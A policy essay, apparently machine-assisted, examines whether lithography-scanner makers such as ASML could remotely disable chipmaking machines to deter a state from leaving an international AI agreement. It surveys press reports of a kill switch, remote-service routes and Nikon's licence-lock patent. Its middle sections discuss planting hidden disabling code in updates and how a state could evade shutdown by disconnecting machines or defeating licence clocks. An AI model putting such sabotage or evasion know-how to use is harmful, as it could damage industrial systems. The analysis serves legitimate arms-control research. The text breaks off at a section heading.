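# Remote disablement of chipmaking lithography machines as a deterrent to leaving an AI agreement

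## Scanners, their makers and the problem of a state that leaves an AI agreement

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and making an advanced AI chip takes dozens of passes through one. Most of the world's scanners come from one Dutch company, ASML, which continues to update and repair them in its customers' chip factories, or fabs. This ongoing service suggests a way to enforce an international agreement limiting AI. If a state left the agreement and used its fabs to make AI chips without restriction, ASML might stop the scanners from working. It could send a command over a network (a remote shutdown), let the software keys that scanners need to run expire (a licence lock), or withhold updates, parts and engineers (service denial). The term "disablement" covers all three. Press reports since 2024 that ASML can switch off some of its machines remotely have made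 the idea more than hypothetical.

### How a scanner prints a chip

A fab builds a chip layer by layer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and loads it into the scanner. The scanner shines light onto a mask, a plate that holds the layer's pattern, and lenses or mirrors project a shrunken image of the pattern onto one small field of the wafer. The stage under the wafer then moves, and the scanner prints the next field. The fab then develops the film, etches the pattern into the material below and starts on the next layer. Each layer must line up with the one beneath it, and the accuracy of that fit is called overlay. In ASML's newest model, the stage places the wafer to within a nanometre and checks its position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* No operator could run such a machine without its software, so the software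 is an important part of the vendor's hold over it.

The wavelength of the light largely decides how fine a pattern can be. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis gives the standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature the scanner can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ depends on the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion DUV scanner uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35, so its limit is about 36 nanometres. An EUV scanner uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres. The standard model has an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres.

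Air absorbs EUV light, so the whole optical path runs in a vacuum. The machine makes the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin with a laser every second. ASML shipped sample machines in 2006, as Nikkei Asia recounts, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and South Korea's Samsung were not using EUV machines to make their most advanced processors until 2019. One EUV scanner can cost $300 million, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

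Fabs without EUV have a way round the limit. In multi-patterning, a fab builds up one layer from several exposures, each printing part of a pattern too dense to print at once. A related method, self-aligned quadruple patterning, prints one coarse set of lines, uses deposition and etching to turn each line into four, and then trims them with further exposures. TSMC and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, both reached the 7-nanometre generation this way, SemiAnalysis notes. (The generation names no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip.)

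Analysts disagree about how much further the method can go. SemiAnalysis calculates that immersion scanners could make even the tightest wiring in TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, call the approach inefficient, hard to scale and prone to defects, and think it becomes steadily less competitive from 5 nanometres down. Both can be right, because the second judgement is about competitiveness, and a government racing for AI chips might not care what each chip costs.

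A state that left the agreement would care about scanner time. A layer that takes three exposures occupies a scanner about three times as long as a layer that takes one, so a fleet that relies on multi-patterning produces fewer chips per machine. Tom's Hardware points out that in China, every exposure used in place of EUV takes up hours that a small fleet cannot spare. Losing a scanner to disablement would therefore hurt a state more if it relied on multi-patterning.

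### Who makes scanners and where they stand

Only ASML and two Japanese companies, Canon and Nikon, have a significant share of the world market. ASML has about 83% of it and all of the EUV segment, according to *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* in Tom's Hardware. It shipped 48 EUV scanners and 131 immersion scanners in 2025. Nikon also makes immersion scanners, and Chinese immersion scanners went into production in 2026, though Tom's Hardware reports that late deliveries from local suppliers have limited output. Immersion scanners still print most of the layers on every advanced chip, so even a fab full of EUV machines would stop if its immersion machines did.

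Most EUV machines are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel have their leading fabs. Japan and Ireland have smaller numbers. A firm count by country is hard to find because the published breakdowns cover sales, not installed machines. In the first quarter of 2026, South Korea took 45% of ASML's system sales, Taiwan 23%, China 19% and the United States 12%, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. These shares include all types of machine and vary widely between quarters. China's share was 36% one quarter earlier, Quartz (2026) reports.

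ASML acknowledges no EUV scanners in China. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked what would have been the first delivery, to SMIC in 2019. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one had reached China. ASML denied it, and Gilli and colleagues noted a month later that no evidence had become public.

Counts of China's older machines differ by a factor of more than four, mostly because they cover different things. The most familiar number, 1,400, comes from an interview with ASML's China president, Shen Bo, in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). It includes metrology machines, which measure wafers rather than print on them, and scanners too coarse for advanced chips. Liang and Hsiao, in *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China*, thought that most of the machines might not serve advanced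 processes. A second number, 600, comes from a mistranslation of the same interview. It was ASML's target for yearly DUV production worldwide, according to a correction to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*.

The relevant figure for AI chips is smaller. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch news site IO+, reports that more than 300 DUV machines are now running in Chinese fabs. It does not specify immersion machines, but the number makes sense only for them, because China already had more DUV machines than that in 2023. Immersion scanners are used to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The total of 1,400 is too broad, and it is also out of date because China bought €8.92 billion worth of ASML's tools in 2024 alone, according to Nikkei Asia.

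### Why agreements watch fabs, and what breakout means

Proposals for AI agreements concentrate on chips because few places can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. It proposes tracking each chip from the facility to its data centre, and tracking EUV scanners to prevent hidden production lines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that inspectors can estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines.

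These measures are meant for states that cheat in secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists the ways to make AI chips secretly: under-report what declared machines produce, hide extra machines inside a declared fab, or build a secret fab. A state that withdraws openly needs none of these methods, because its declared fabs are already built and staffed. Inspectors still in the country might report the switch to unrestricted chips on the day it happened, but they could not stop it.

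For a state that leaves the agreement, breakout is the time between withdrawal and having a militarily or strategically useful stock of unrestricted AI chips. The other parties have only that long to respond. Some of that time is needed to build data centres for the chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites about four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt one. Breakout time also shrinks as an agreement ages. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two AI powers during which installed computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later it would need 5.74 months. The inputs are illustrative, but in general, chips that accumulate lawfully during a pause shorten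 the warning when a party breaks it.

Disabling scanners can stop a state from adding chips, but it does not affect the chips already in the state's data centres. If those are enough for what the state plans to do, disablement will not save the agreement.

### What the proposals say about a party that leaves

The two 2024 papers cover defection only briefly. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to later work. Scher and Thiergart exclude withdrawal and enforcement from their scope, and concede that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a member that later breaks the deal.

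The fullest treatment is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants superintelligence prohibited until it is safe to build. The treaty is designed with defection in mind. Chip production must halt wherever monitoring is not feasible. The governing council, at first just the United States and China, may cap yearly output so that no party can stockpile enough chips for a quick breakout. Chips can move fairly freely between members, but any sale of chipmaking equipment needs the council's unanimous consent, after it has weighed the risk that the buyer will withdraw. Equipment is controlled more tightly because a fab can produce chips for many years, whereas a chip is useful for only a few.

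Under the draft agreement, a party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, including scanners, from its territory or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision. But the departing state has to do this itself, and a state intent on breakout has strong reasons not to. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. For such cases, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

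Vendor disablement would fit in the wide gap between a promise to dismantle and an air strike. None of the three proposals includes it. The draft's commentary comes close, with two optional mechanisms to make withdrawal harder: mutual kill switches in the American and Chinese chip clusters, and a licensing scheme under which chips stop working unless several parties keep approving them. Both act on the chips, but the licensing scheme would be a licence lock if applied to scanners.

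The wider literature has the same gap. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) categorized the measures in eight proposals, including these three. Four of the eight contain kill switches for AI chips, three contain fab inspections and two contain export controls on fab equipment, but the tables have no category for switching off equipment already delivered. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that chip production could be halted in the worst case because so few fabs exist, but they set aside questions of sovereignty, and a fab's host government may well object. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists deactivating specific fabs, with satellites and electricity monitoring to confirm it, but doesn't specify who would deactivate them.

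The omission is a little surprising, because scanners look like the easier target. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and that hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. China has hundreds of immersion scanners, each at least the size of a small room, and the vendor installed them.

### Denial and punishment

A threat can deter a state by denial, which persuades it that an attempt would fail, or by punishment, which persuades it that the consequences would be too severe even if the attempt succeeded. Scher and colleagues have denial in mind when they argue for gathering AI chips in a few known sites, where other states could disable them if necessary.

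Disablement could work as denial if the scanners stopped soon after the state withdrew and stayed down for longer than the breakout would take. Its effect would depend on how many AI chips the state could still make with the machines it kept running, repaired or replaced. A shutdown that delayed the state by three months would hardly count as denial unless the other parties caught up or acted in that time.

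Remote disablement could work as punishment even if it failed to cut off a state's supply of AI chips. The immersion scanners that make those chips also make chips for phones, cars and defence equipment. A state might keep enough scanners running to supply its AI programme and still lose much of the rest of its chip industry. Leaders who believe that advanced AI will decide the balance of power may accept that loss, as North Korea accepted sanctions. Denial requires much more of the technology, but it does not depend on how much loss leaders will accept.

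### Which state might withdraw

China is the main case in the sources because most proposals imagine an agreement built around the United States and China, and because China has a large fleet of scanners from a vendor in an American-allied country and makes AI chips on them. Export controls have also already tested part of the threat. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would go further and end the servicing of immersion scanners in China.

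Other states could leave too, most obviously the United States. It would be an awkward target because ASML's EUV light source comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, and a team in Connecticut supplies the part that handles the mask. Taiwan and South Korea have the fabs that could produce the most AI chips after a breakout. Taiwan might not be a formal party; Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections by separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan and South Korea are also more exposed than China in one respect, since their best fabs depend on EUV scanners, which only ASML sells.

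## What has been reported about switching ASML's machines off

Almost everything publicly known about a remote shut-off for ASML's machines comes from one Bloomberg story, published on 21 May 2024 and reprinted in full by the South African site TechCentral. The story was about a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and all its sources for the shut-off were anonymous.

### The Bloomberg report of May 2024

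The lead reporters, Diederik Baazil, Cagan Koc and Jordan Robertson, relied on at least four people. Two said that US officials had privately raised worries with Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts about what would happen if China attacked Taiwan. Two others described a meeting between the Dutch government and ASML about this threat, at which the company reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. They were reporting the company's assurance and did not claim that anyone had tested the ability. ASML also had a reason to reassure the officials, because it needs government licences for its exports.

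The same two people said the Netherlands had run simulations of a possible invasion to assess the risks. Bloomberg gave no further details. The description fits a policy exercise about the effects of a war, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone rehearsed switching off a scanner.

The shut-off that Bloomberg reported applies to EUV scanners. Bloomberg mentions ASML's next-best machines, immersion DUV scanners, only because the Dutch had begun to restrict their export. These are the machines that China uses to make AI chips. They may have a similar function, but Bloomberg's sources did not say so.

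The story gives very little detail on how the shut-off works. It reports that an EUV scanner needs regular servicing and updates, and that "as part of that" ASML can force it to stop, which would act as a kill switch. This could mean that ASML would send a stop command over the connection it uses for remote service, or that it would hide the stop in a software update, which a suspicious customer might decline to install. The sources did not explain whether the scanner has to be online, how long it would stay down or whether its owner could restart it, all of which anyone weighing the shut-off as a deterrent would need to know.

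Bloomberg also reported that TSMC has ways to disable the machines, but didn't describe them. According to the same story, ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, under which they do part of the routine maintenance and have access to their machines' systems. This may explain TSMC's ability, since a chipmaker with that access could presumably stop its own scanners. It would also be better able than most chipmakers to keep them running against ASML's wishes.

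ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not respond.

### What other outlets added

Other outlets made the claims sound firmer when they retold the story. Data Center Dynamics reported a belief that the kill switch had been added during servicing, which implies a purpose-built feature, whereas Bloomberg's sources had described only an ability to disable the machines. Data Center Dynamics also attributed the simulations to ASML instead of the Netherlands, which makes them sound like tests of the switch. The Bangkok Post changed Bloomberg's opening, which said there were ways to disable the machines, to say that "plans are in place" to do so.

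Some outlets also changed who had given assurances, or to whom. According to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024), TSMC gave the same assurances as ASML. According to heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan*, ASML gave its assurance to the US government. Bloomberg had reported neither. Evertiq's headline, *ASML: we can disable our machines remotely*, attributed the claim to ASML, which had refused to comment. The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) was more careful: it speculated that a kill switch might be somewhere in the "millions of lines of code" that ASML says its systems run on, but called the company's power to stop the machines uncertain.

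Bloomberg's sources were talking about EUV scanners in Taiwan, but IO+'s *How power politics and morality issues invaded ASML's boardroom* (2024) places the machines in China. This is the most misleading change for anyone thinking about an AI agreement, because a reader would conclude that ASML can switch off China's own fabs.

### Statements on the record

Two days after the story appeared, a Taiwanese lawmaker asked the new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it. Wu replied that "it can be done", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024), because if a machine is linked online, someone can control it remotely, including stopping it. Wu was speaking about networked machines in general and did not claim to know of a particular switch in ASML's scanners.

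*美媒:阿斯麦向荷兰政府保证*, an article by Ni and Li in China's *Global Times*, quoted a similar argument from Luo Guozhao, the Chinese founder of a technology company. Luo thought that disabling a scanner remotely would not be hard. Many machines have network functions that let the maker upgrade them and diagnose faults, Luo said, and in an extreme case the maker could use the same functions for sabotage. Luo added that people in the industry know this well but avoid discussing it because it would harm a company's image.

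That would explain ASML's silence, but so would ordinary discretion. ASML told the Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025), in written answers on a different matter, that it never shares information about its customers. Its refusal to comment is therefore poor evidence for or against a switch.

The closest TSMC has come to a public statement about a shut-off predates the Bloomberg story. In an interview that CNN (2022) broadcast on 31 July 2022, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable. Bloomberg quoted this as a hint at the shut-off but left out Liu's reason. The Taipei Times (2022) quoted him as saying that the factories depend on a "real-time connection with the outside world", through which Europe, Japan and the United States provide materials, chemicals, spare parts and help with diagnosing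 faults in engineering software. Liu also told CNN that during the pandemic TSMC's engineers had worked with colleagues in the Netherlands through augmented-reality glasses. Without outside supplies and help, a fab like this would gradually run down even if nobody could switch its machines off remotely.

In 2025 ASML forcefully denied a separate allegation, that it had offered to spy for the United States. Press coverage of *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), a book about the company by Baazil and Koc, two of the Bloomberg reporters, had centred on that allegation. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf factually incorrect. Telling Dutch officials that it could disable a machine would not amount to an offer to do so, so the denial does not affect the 2024 claim.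 ASML has neither confirmed nor denied the shut-off in public, and there is no known public demonstration of one.

The claim that ASML can remotely disable its EUV scanners is still plausible. The scanners cannot run without software, ASML updates that software, and two people described a meeting at which the company said it could disable them. But the meeting was about a situation in which the scanners' owner would want them to stop.

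### A willing owner and a resisting one

If China invaded Taiwan, TSMC and ASML would be on the same side. TSMC's staff could keep the network connection open, accept whatever ASML sent and, if the connection failed, stop the scanners themselves. The invaders would then have to restart the machines without ASML, and perhaps without the people who normally run them. Evertiq wrote that the specialist technicians were unlikely to stay.

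A state that left an AI agreement would start from a much better position. Its scanners would be running, and its government, chipmakers and engineers would all want to keep them running. The government would also choose when to leave, and before announcing anything it could have its fabs disconnect their scanners, refuse new software and stockpile spare parts. By the time ASML had grounds to send a shutdown command, the scanners might no longer be connected to receive it.

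ASML could avoid this problem by acting before the withdrawal, but it would then be acting on a suspicion to disable the fabs of a state that was still a party to the agreement. Otherwise, the scanner would already need to contain a mechanism for stopping it, such as a licence lock. Bloomberg's sources did not mention any such mechanism.

The reported ability is therefore poorly suited to use against any of the states likely to withdraw. China would resist, and the report does not cover the ASML machines China is known to have. Taiwan and South Korea have the EUV scanners that the report does cover, but if either withdrew, the chipmakers that might have helped ASML against an invader would probably work against ASML.

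Even a successful shutdown would come after some chips had left the fab. Gerrit van der Wees, a former Dutch diplomat, told IO+ that if ASML waited for China to invade Taiwan, the chips it wanted to stop China from making would already be in China's ships and planes. He wanted ASML to stop supplying China altogether. The cap on yearly chip output in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is meant to address the same problem.

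### What ASML claims to know about its machines

In 2026, US officials believed they had found an EUV scanner whose owner would resist having it disabled. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that the US government thought such a machine could be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The dispute became public on 19 June. US officials claimed to have evidence that ASML had sent EUV-related components and transport equipment to China, but they repeatedly declined to show it, according to The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML's top chip tools is in China*.

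ASML denied all of it, telling Reuters that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine", as Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in July, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), that there was no cause for enforcement action at that point. He would not discuss in public whether the Americans had shared any evidence.

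In its defence, ASML circulated a document in Washington that accounts for 340 EUV systems, with 314 in operation, 26 retired and none in China, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. In the same document, ASML stated that it monitors the systems remotely and that nobody can move or repair them without its help, according to Particle's summary, *U.S. Officials Tell ASML They Fear an EUV Lithography Machine*. Some weeks earlier, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had told the news site TechCrunch that every EUV machine the company has shipped is either in monitored use or back with ASML in pieces, according to AI Directory's summary of the interview.

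If this is accurate, ASML would be a useful source for inspectors, because it would notice when an EUV scanner moved or stopped sending data. But if a fab cut the data link, ASML could no longer tell from the data whether the scanner was printing wafers. The customer also controls ASML's access to the machine. In an account of its customer support work, ASML describes a specialist who reviews a broken machine's data remotely while engineers work on it in the fab, and who asks the customer for more time on the machine when the repair requires it. A link that carries data out of a fab also does not prove that ASML can send a stop command in.

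The claims also come from a company that was under accusation, with its export licences at risk, and had strong reason to say its monitoring had no gaps. They did not settle the matter in Washington, partly because a register of complete machines does not resolve a suspicion about components. The claims cover only EUV machines, and ASML has made no comparable public claim about the immersion scanners in China, whose number outsiders can only estimate.

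In its public defence over a machine supposedly owned by a hostile party, ASML argued that an EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and depends on ASML for constant servicing, so moving one unnoticed would be close to impossible and running one without ASML's knowledge would be harder still. It did not argue that it could switch off a stray machine.

Frans-Paul van der Putten, a China specialist at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, had already made that dependence his main point in 2024. He told IO+ that ASML's machines do not work unless ASML maintains them, and that TSMC's factories lose their value if their network of suppliers stops. An invasion of Taiwan would end both the maintenance and the supplies. On this view, a stop button is unnecessary because the machines would stop working without ASML's maintenance.

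Withholding parts and engineers takes longer to work than a remote command, but a resisting owner would find it harder to defeat, because a fab can unplug a cable but cannot make a foreign company service its machines. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV scanners "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, but they did not say how many weeks or months that would take, and they did not discuss immersion scanners. If an immersion scanner ran for a year without ASML's help, it would still be printing AI chips when a gigawatt data centre built at the fastest pace now planned was ready to use them.

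## How a shutdown could reach a scanner

To shut down a scanner remotely, ASML would have to get a command or file from its offices to the machine inside a customer's fab, and the machine would have to act on it. ASML and its suppliers have described the route in some detail, but they are not known to have published anything explaining what would make the scanner stop.

### The route into the fab

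ASML reaches its machines through secureWISE, a remote-access system that other makers of chip equipment also use. *Equipment and Fab Integration Solutions* (Reback and Gerhardt, 2025) is the fullest public account of how ASML uses it. It is a set of slides from a conference held by PDF Solutions, the American company that now runs secureWISE. In it, Eduard Gerhardt, a systems engineer at ASML, wrote that ASML has used secureWISE since 2005 and that the system supports all of ASML's equipment. That includes immersion scanners, which the 2024 reports of a shut-off did not cover, though customers may not have connected every machine. PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Data Sheet* claims that nearly all production fabs using 300-millimetre wafers, the size for advanced chips, are connected. If so, most of the Chinese fabs that matter for AI are probably connected, though no public list is known to confirm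 it.

A message from ASML has to pass through three gateways. The first is ASML's own network, where ASML decides which of its staff can log in. The message then enters ServiceNet, a private network that PDF Solutions keeps separate from the internet. Telit's *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*, a data sheet from the system's previous operator, places the network's hubs in New York, London and Taiwan.

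The last gateway is a secureWISE server inside the fab, behind the customer's own firewall. It checks each user's identity and permissions and logs each action, according to PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Balancing Security and Access in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. It also scans every file for viruses, including software updates for the machines. PDF Solutions maintains the server, but the fab's administrators decide which outsiders can reach which machine, according to the company's *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*. ASML therefore needs both PDF Solutions and the customer to let a message through. The customer can close the route on its own by withdrawing a permission, blocking the server at the firewall or unplugging a cable.

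Gerhardt listed what ASML does over this connection. It downloads data files, on a schedule or when an engineer wants them, and automatically monitors the machines' performance. Its engineers can view a machine's screen remotely and, if the operator in the fab approves, take control of it. ASML can also "send authorized commands to equipment". ASML's job notice *Customer Connectivity Architect* also lists software updates, remote machine management and chat with operators.

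The authorised commands are the closest thing in the public record to a way to send a shutdown command. Gerhardt did not list them, and the most drastic might be a request for a diagnostic test. The slides list operator approval as a condition for remote control but not for these commands, so some of them may run without anyone in the fab approving each one. Even then, the fab's administrators could cut off all of ASML's access to the machine.

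Scanners can also run without the connection, at least for a time. ASML, founded in 1984, sold lithography machines for two decades before it had secureWISE. Jurgen Zijlstra, an ASML support engineer, was involved in looking for a remote connection from 1999 and introduced secureWISE to customers in 2005 and 2006, according to *Jurgen Zijlstra*, a biography from SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association. Newer machines depend more on the connection, and Gerhardt wrote that lithography equipment requires monitoring around the clock. Engineers use monitoring to help predict and diagnose faults, so losing it would slow repairs, but nothing in the slides suggests that a scanner stops when the data link goes down.

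### A direct stop command

The simplest design is a command to stop. An ASML employee would select the scanners and send the command through ServiceNet to the fab's server. The server would check the employee's permissions and pass the command to the scanners, which would then stop exposing wafers and refuse new jobs.

The route by which a shutdown command could reach a scanner is documented, but the command itself is not. The claim that EUV scanners have such a command rests on the anonymous sources from 2024, and a command for immersion scanners is hypothetical.

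A shutdown command would not reach scanners that a fab had already disconnected. If the command did get through, the fab could try to restart the scanner, since fabs stop their own scanners for maintenance and know how to start them again. A lasting shutdown would need to change something in the machine, for example by deleting the calibration data it needs to position a wafer or by setting a lock that only ASML could release. A command that did this would amount to a software change, so ASML might prefer to send one instead.

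### A disabling change in a software update

ASML could write the disabling change into an ordinary software release. The release could reach the fab over secureWISE or on an engineer's service laptop. The virus scan at the fab's server would probably miss it, because such scans mostly look for known malicious code and this would be the vendor's own software. Once the fab had installed the release, the scanner could stop immediately, on a set date, or when it received a signal.

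Here too, the delivery route is documented, but the disabling change is hypothetical. Such a change would be hard to find among the millions of lines of code that control ASML's lithography systems.

But a fab does not need to find the change if it can refuse the update. A scanner that printed good wafers yesterday will usually print them today on the same software, so a state that had left an agreement could freeze every machine at its current version. While the state was still in the agreement, its fabs could try each release on one scanner and wait before installing it on the others. This would not look suspicious, because careful fabs have good reasons to test what they install. SEMI's 2022 security standard for fab equipment, E187, also addresses patch management, according to Padmanabhan's *New SEMI White Paper Offers Guidance on SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Standard Compliance*.

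ASML could get round a refusal by planting the change years in advance, while the state was still a member. If a signal from ASML triggers the change, the fab can block the signal by disconnecting. If a fixed date triggers it, the change will also stop the scanners of a state that has kept its promises, unless ASML keeps sending something to postpone the date. The change would then amount to an expiring licence that the customer doesn't know about. A secret change also couldn't deter a government from leaving the agreement, because the government wouldn't know about it.

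### A licence that expires unless ASML renews it

A state that has left an agreement can block any message from entering its fabs, but it cannot easily forge one that requires ASML's cryptographic key. Cutting a scanner's connection would therefore defeat a shutdown that relies on a stop message, but it would not keep the scanner running if the scanner needs messages made with that key to operate.

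Nikon patented a lock of this kind for scanners. *Substrate processing system, method of confirmation of its state of use* (Suzuki, Okita and Yamaguchi, 2015) describes the design, which Nikon first filed in Japan in 2004. Nikon wanted to stop customers from selling used machines, along with its control software, to third parties without asking.

The lock works as follows:

1. Nikon and the customer agree on terms, including a start date and an end date. Nikon encrypts them in a licence file, together with details that identify the machine and its network, and the file goes onto the scanner's control computer.
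2. When the scanner starts up, the computer decrypts the file and compares the end date with a password-protected clock in the chamber that surrounds the scanner. It can repeat the check during production, as often as every change of wafer.
3. If the date has passed, the control program shuts the scanner down. Restarting it does not help. It stays off until the customer obtains a new licence file.

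None of these steps needs a connection to Nikon. Suzuki and colleagues assumed that the fab's network would have no outside connection, for security reasons. A customer could receive each new licence as a file on a disk.

The patent also describes ways to stop the machine physically. The lock could jam the arm that carries wafers, close the shutter in front of the light source, or trip the emergency-stop circuit, which only a special key from Nikon could reset.

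In another version, the licence covers a number of wafers or exposures instead of a number of days, so setting back the clock would not extend it. This would suit an agreement that caps chip production, like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Each scanner could have an allowance, and a state that ran its machines harder after leaving would use up that allowance sooner.

The clock is an obvious weak point in a licence based on dates. The inventors also worried that a customer might copy a valid licence file and restore it later, or wait several years for the clock's battery to run out. Their remedies include a second clock, protected memory for the file, and a record of the last known time, so that the computer can detect when the clock shows an earlier one. A government with its own engineers would be much harder to stop than a dealer in used machines, but it would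 at least have to defeat these protections. It could block a stop command or an update just by disconnecting the machine.

The expiring licence is therefore a documented design for scanners, but no public evidence shows that Nikon ever fitted it, and no public ASML document or patent is known to describe an equivalent. The companies' publications do show a market in optional software. Nikon's *Options and Upgrades* lists dozens of extra functions for its scanners, and Nikon sells one of its alignment programs in kits of one, five or ten keys, though that program runs on a separate computer. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, the company earned €8.2 billion that year, a quarter of its sales, from servicing machines and selling upgrades for installed ones. A company that sells upgrades has a reason to lock each one to the machine it was bought for, but the sales figure doesn't show whether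 ASML does this.

If ASML does lock its paid functions, it could let them lapse without stopping the whole scanner. Many of the functions on Nikon's list correct overlay errors. Without these corrections, a scanner might still print wafers, but with more defects, especially in multi-patterning.

Other chipmaking equipment commonly comes with licences in the legal sense, which can't disable a machine by themselves. Under KLA's *Pre-installed Software License Terms* (2019), which apply to the American company's inspection machines, a customer's right to use the software expires "automatically and immediately" if the customer breaks the licence restrictions. The terms oblige the customer to stop using the software, but they don't describe any code that would enforce this. A state that had just left a treaty would be very unlikely to switch off its machines to comply with a software contract.

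If China's scanners have no licence lock today, ASML would need to add one through a software update, and the fabs would have to accept it. The request should come while the agreement is being negotiated, because a state may then accept the lock in exchange for the other side's restraint, but has no reason to accept it after deciding to leave. Regular licence renewals would then give ASML some warning of tampering, because a scanner that kept printing after its licence expired without renewal must have had its lock removed.

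### An interlock against moving or opening the machine

An interlock stops a machine when a sensor or a check detects something forbidden. Like an expiring licence, it needs no message from the vendor. The Nikon patent includes several that respond to a move. The neatest uses only the clock: when the scanner starts up, its computer checks how long it was off and locks it if the gap is more than four or five days. Suzuki and colleagues reasoned that repairs normally take two or three days and moving a machine takes seven to ten, so a scanner that has been off for longer than the limit has probably moved. Other versions compare the machine's network address with the one in the licence, or use a GPS receiver. The GPS version could allow moves of a few hundred metres within a factory, or anywhere in Japan but not abroad.

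Documented scanner designs include these interlocks, but an interlock that locks the machine when somebody opens it, and keeps it locked until the vendor intervenes, is hypothetical. It would also be awkward for ASML to use, because engineers have to open scanners to repair them and would need a way to release the lock. Some customers also do part of the maintenance themselves.

The main weakness of an interlock is that a withdrawing state can avoid triggering it by leaving its scanners in the fabs where they already operate. An interlock would help more against a state that wanted to scatter its scanners among hidden sites before an air strike, or move them out of inspectors' sight. Honest customers could still rearrange their fabs, because ASML already offers a relocation service and its engineers could reset the lock.

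An interlock could also strengthen other forms of disablement. If opening the control cabinet locked the scanner, engineers would find it harder to replace the clock that a licence depends on. With Nikon's check on how long a machine has been switched off, a scanner that broke down after ASML had withdrawn its engineers, and sat idle for a week while the fab found a replacement part, would lock itself on start-up after the repair. But a law-abiding fab that lost power for a week after an earthquake would also find its whole floor of scanners locked, and would need the vendor's help with all of them at once.

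### How long licensed scanners would keep running

Suppose that every scanner has a 90-day licence, that ASML renews each one on its last day, and that the renewal dates are spread evenly across the fleet. When the state leaves, ASML stops renewing. Some licences expire the next day and others have almost 90 days left. The average is 45 days:

average remaining run = L / 2, longest remaining run = L

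where L is the length of the licence. After t days, the share of scanners still running is 1 − t/L. In a fleet of 300, roughly the number of DUV scanners that IO+ reports in China, between three and four would stop each day. After 30 days, 200 would still be running, and after 60 days, 100. In total, the state would get as much scanner time as the full fleet provides in 45 days, or about an eighth of a year's worth.

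The even spread matters because the state chooses when to leave. If every licence expired on the same date, the state could wait for a renewal, leave the next day and run the whole fleet for almost 90 days. It could do the same if ASML let customers renew early. ASML would therefore have to set the renewal dates itself and refuse early renewals.

The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, which is longer than a 90-day licence lasts. If the state began building one on the day it left, all its scanners would stop before the building was ready. It would have to fill the data centre with chips it already had and any it could finish in the 45 days that its scanners would run on average. An annual licence would be much weaker, because the scanners would run for six months on average and some would last a full year.

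All of this assumes that the state's engineers cannot quickly remove the lock. If they can remove it in a month, the length of the licence hardly matters.

### What short licences would cost fabs that comply

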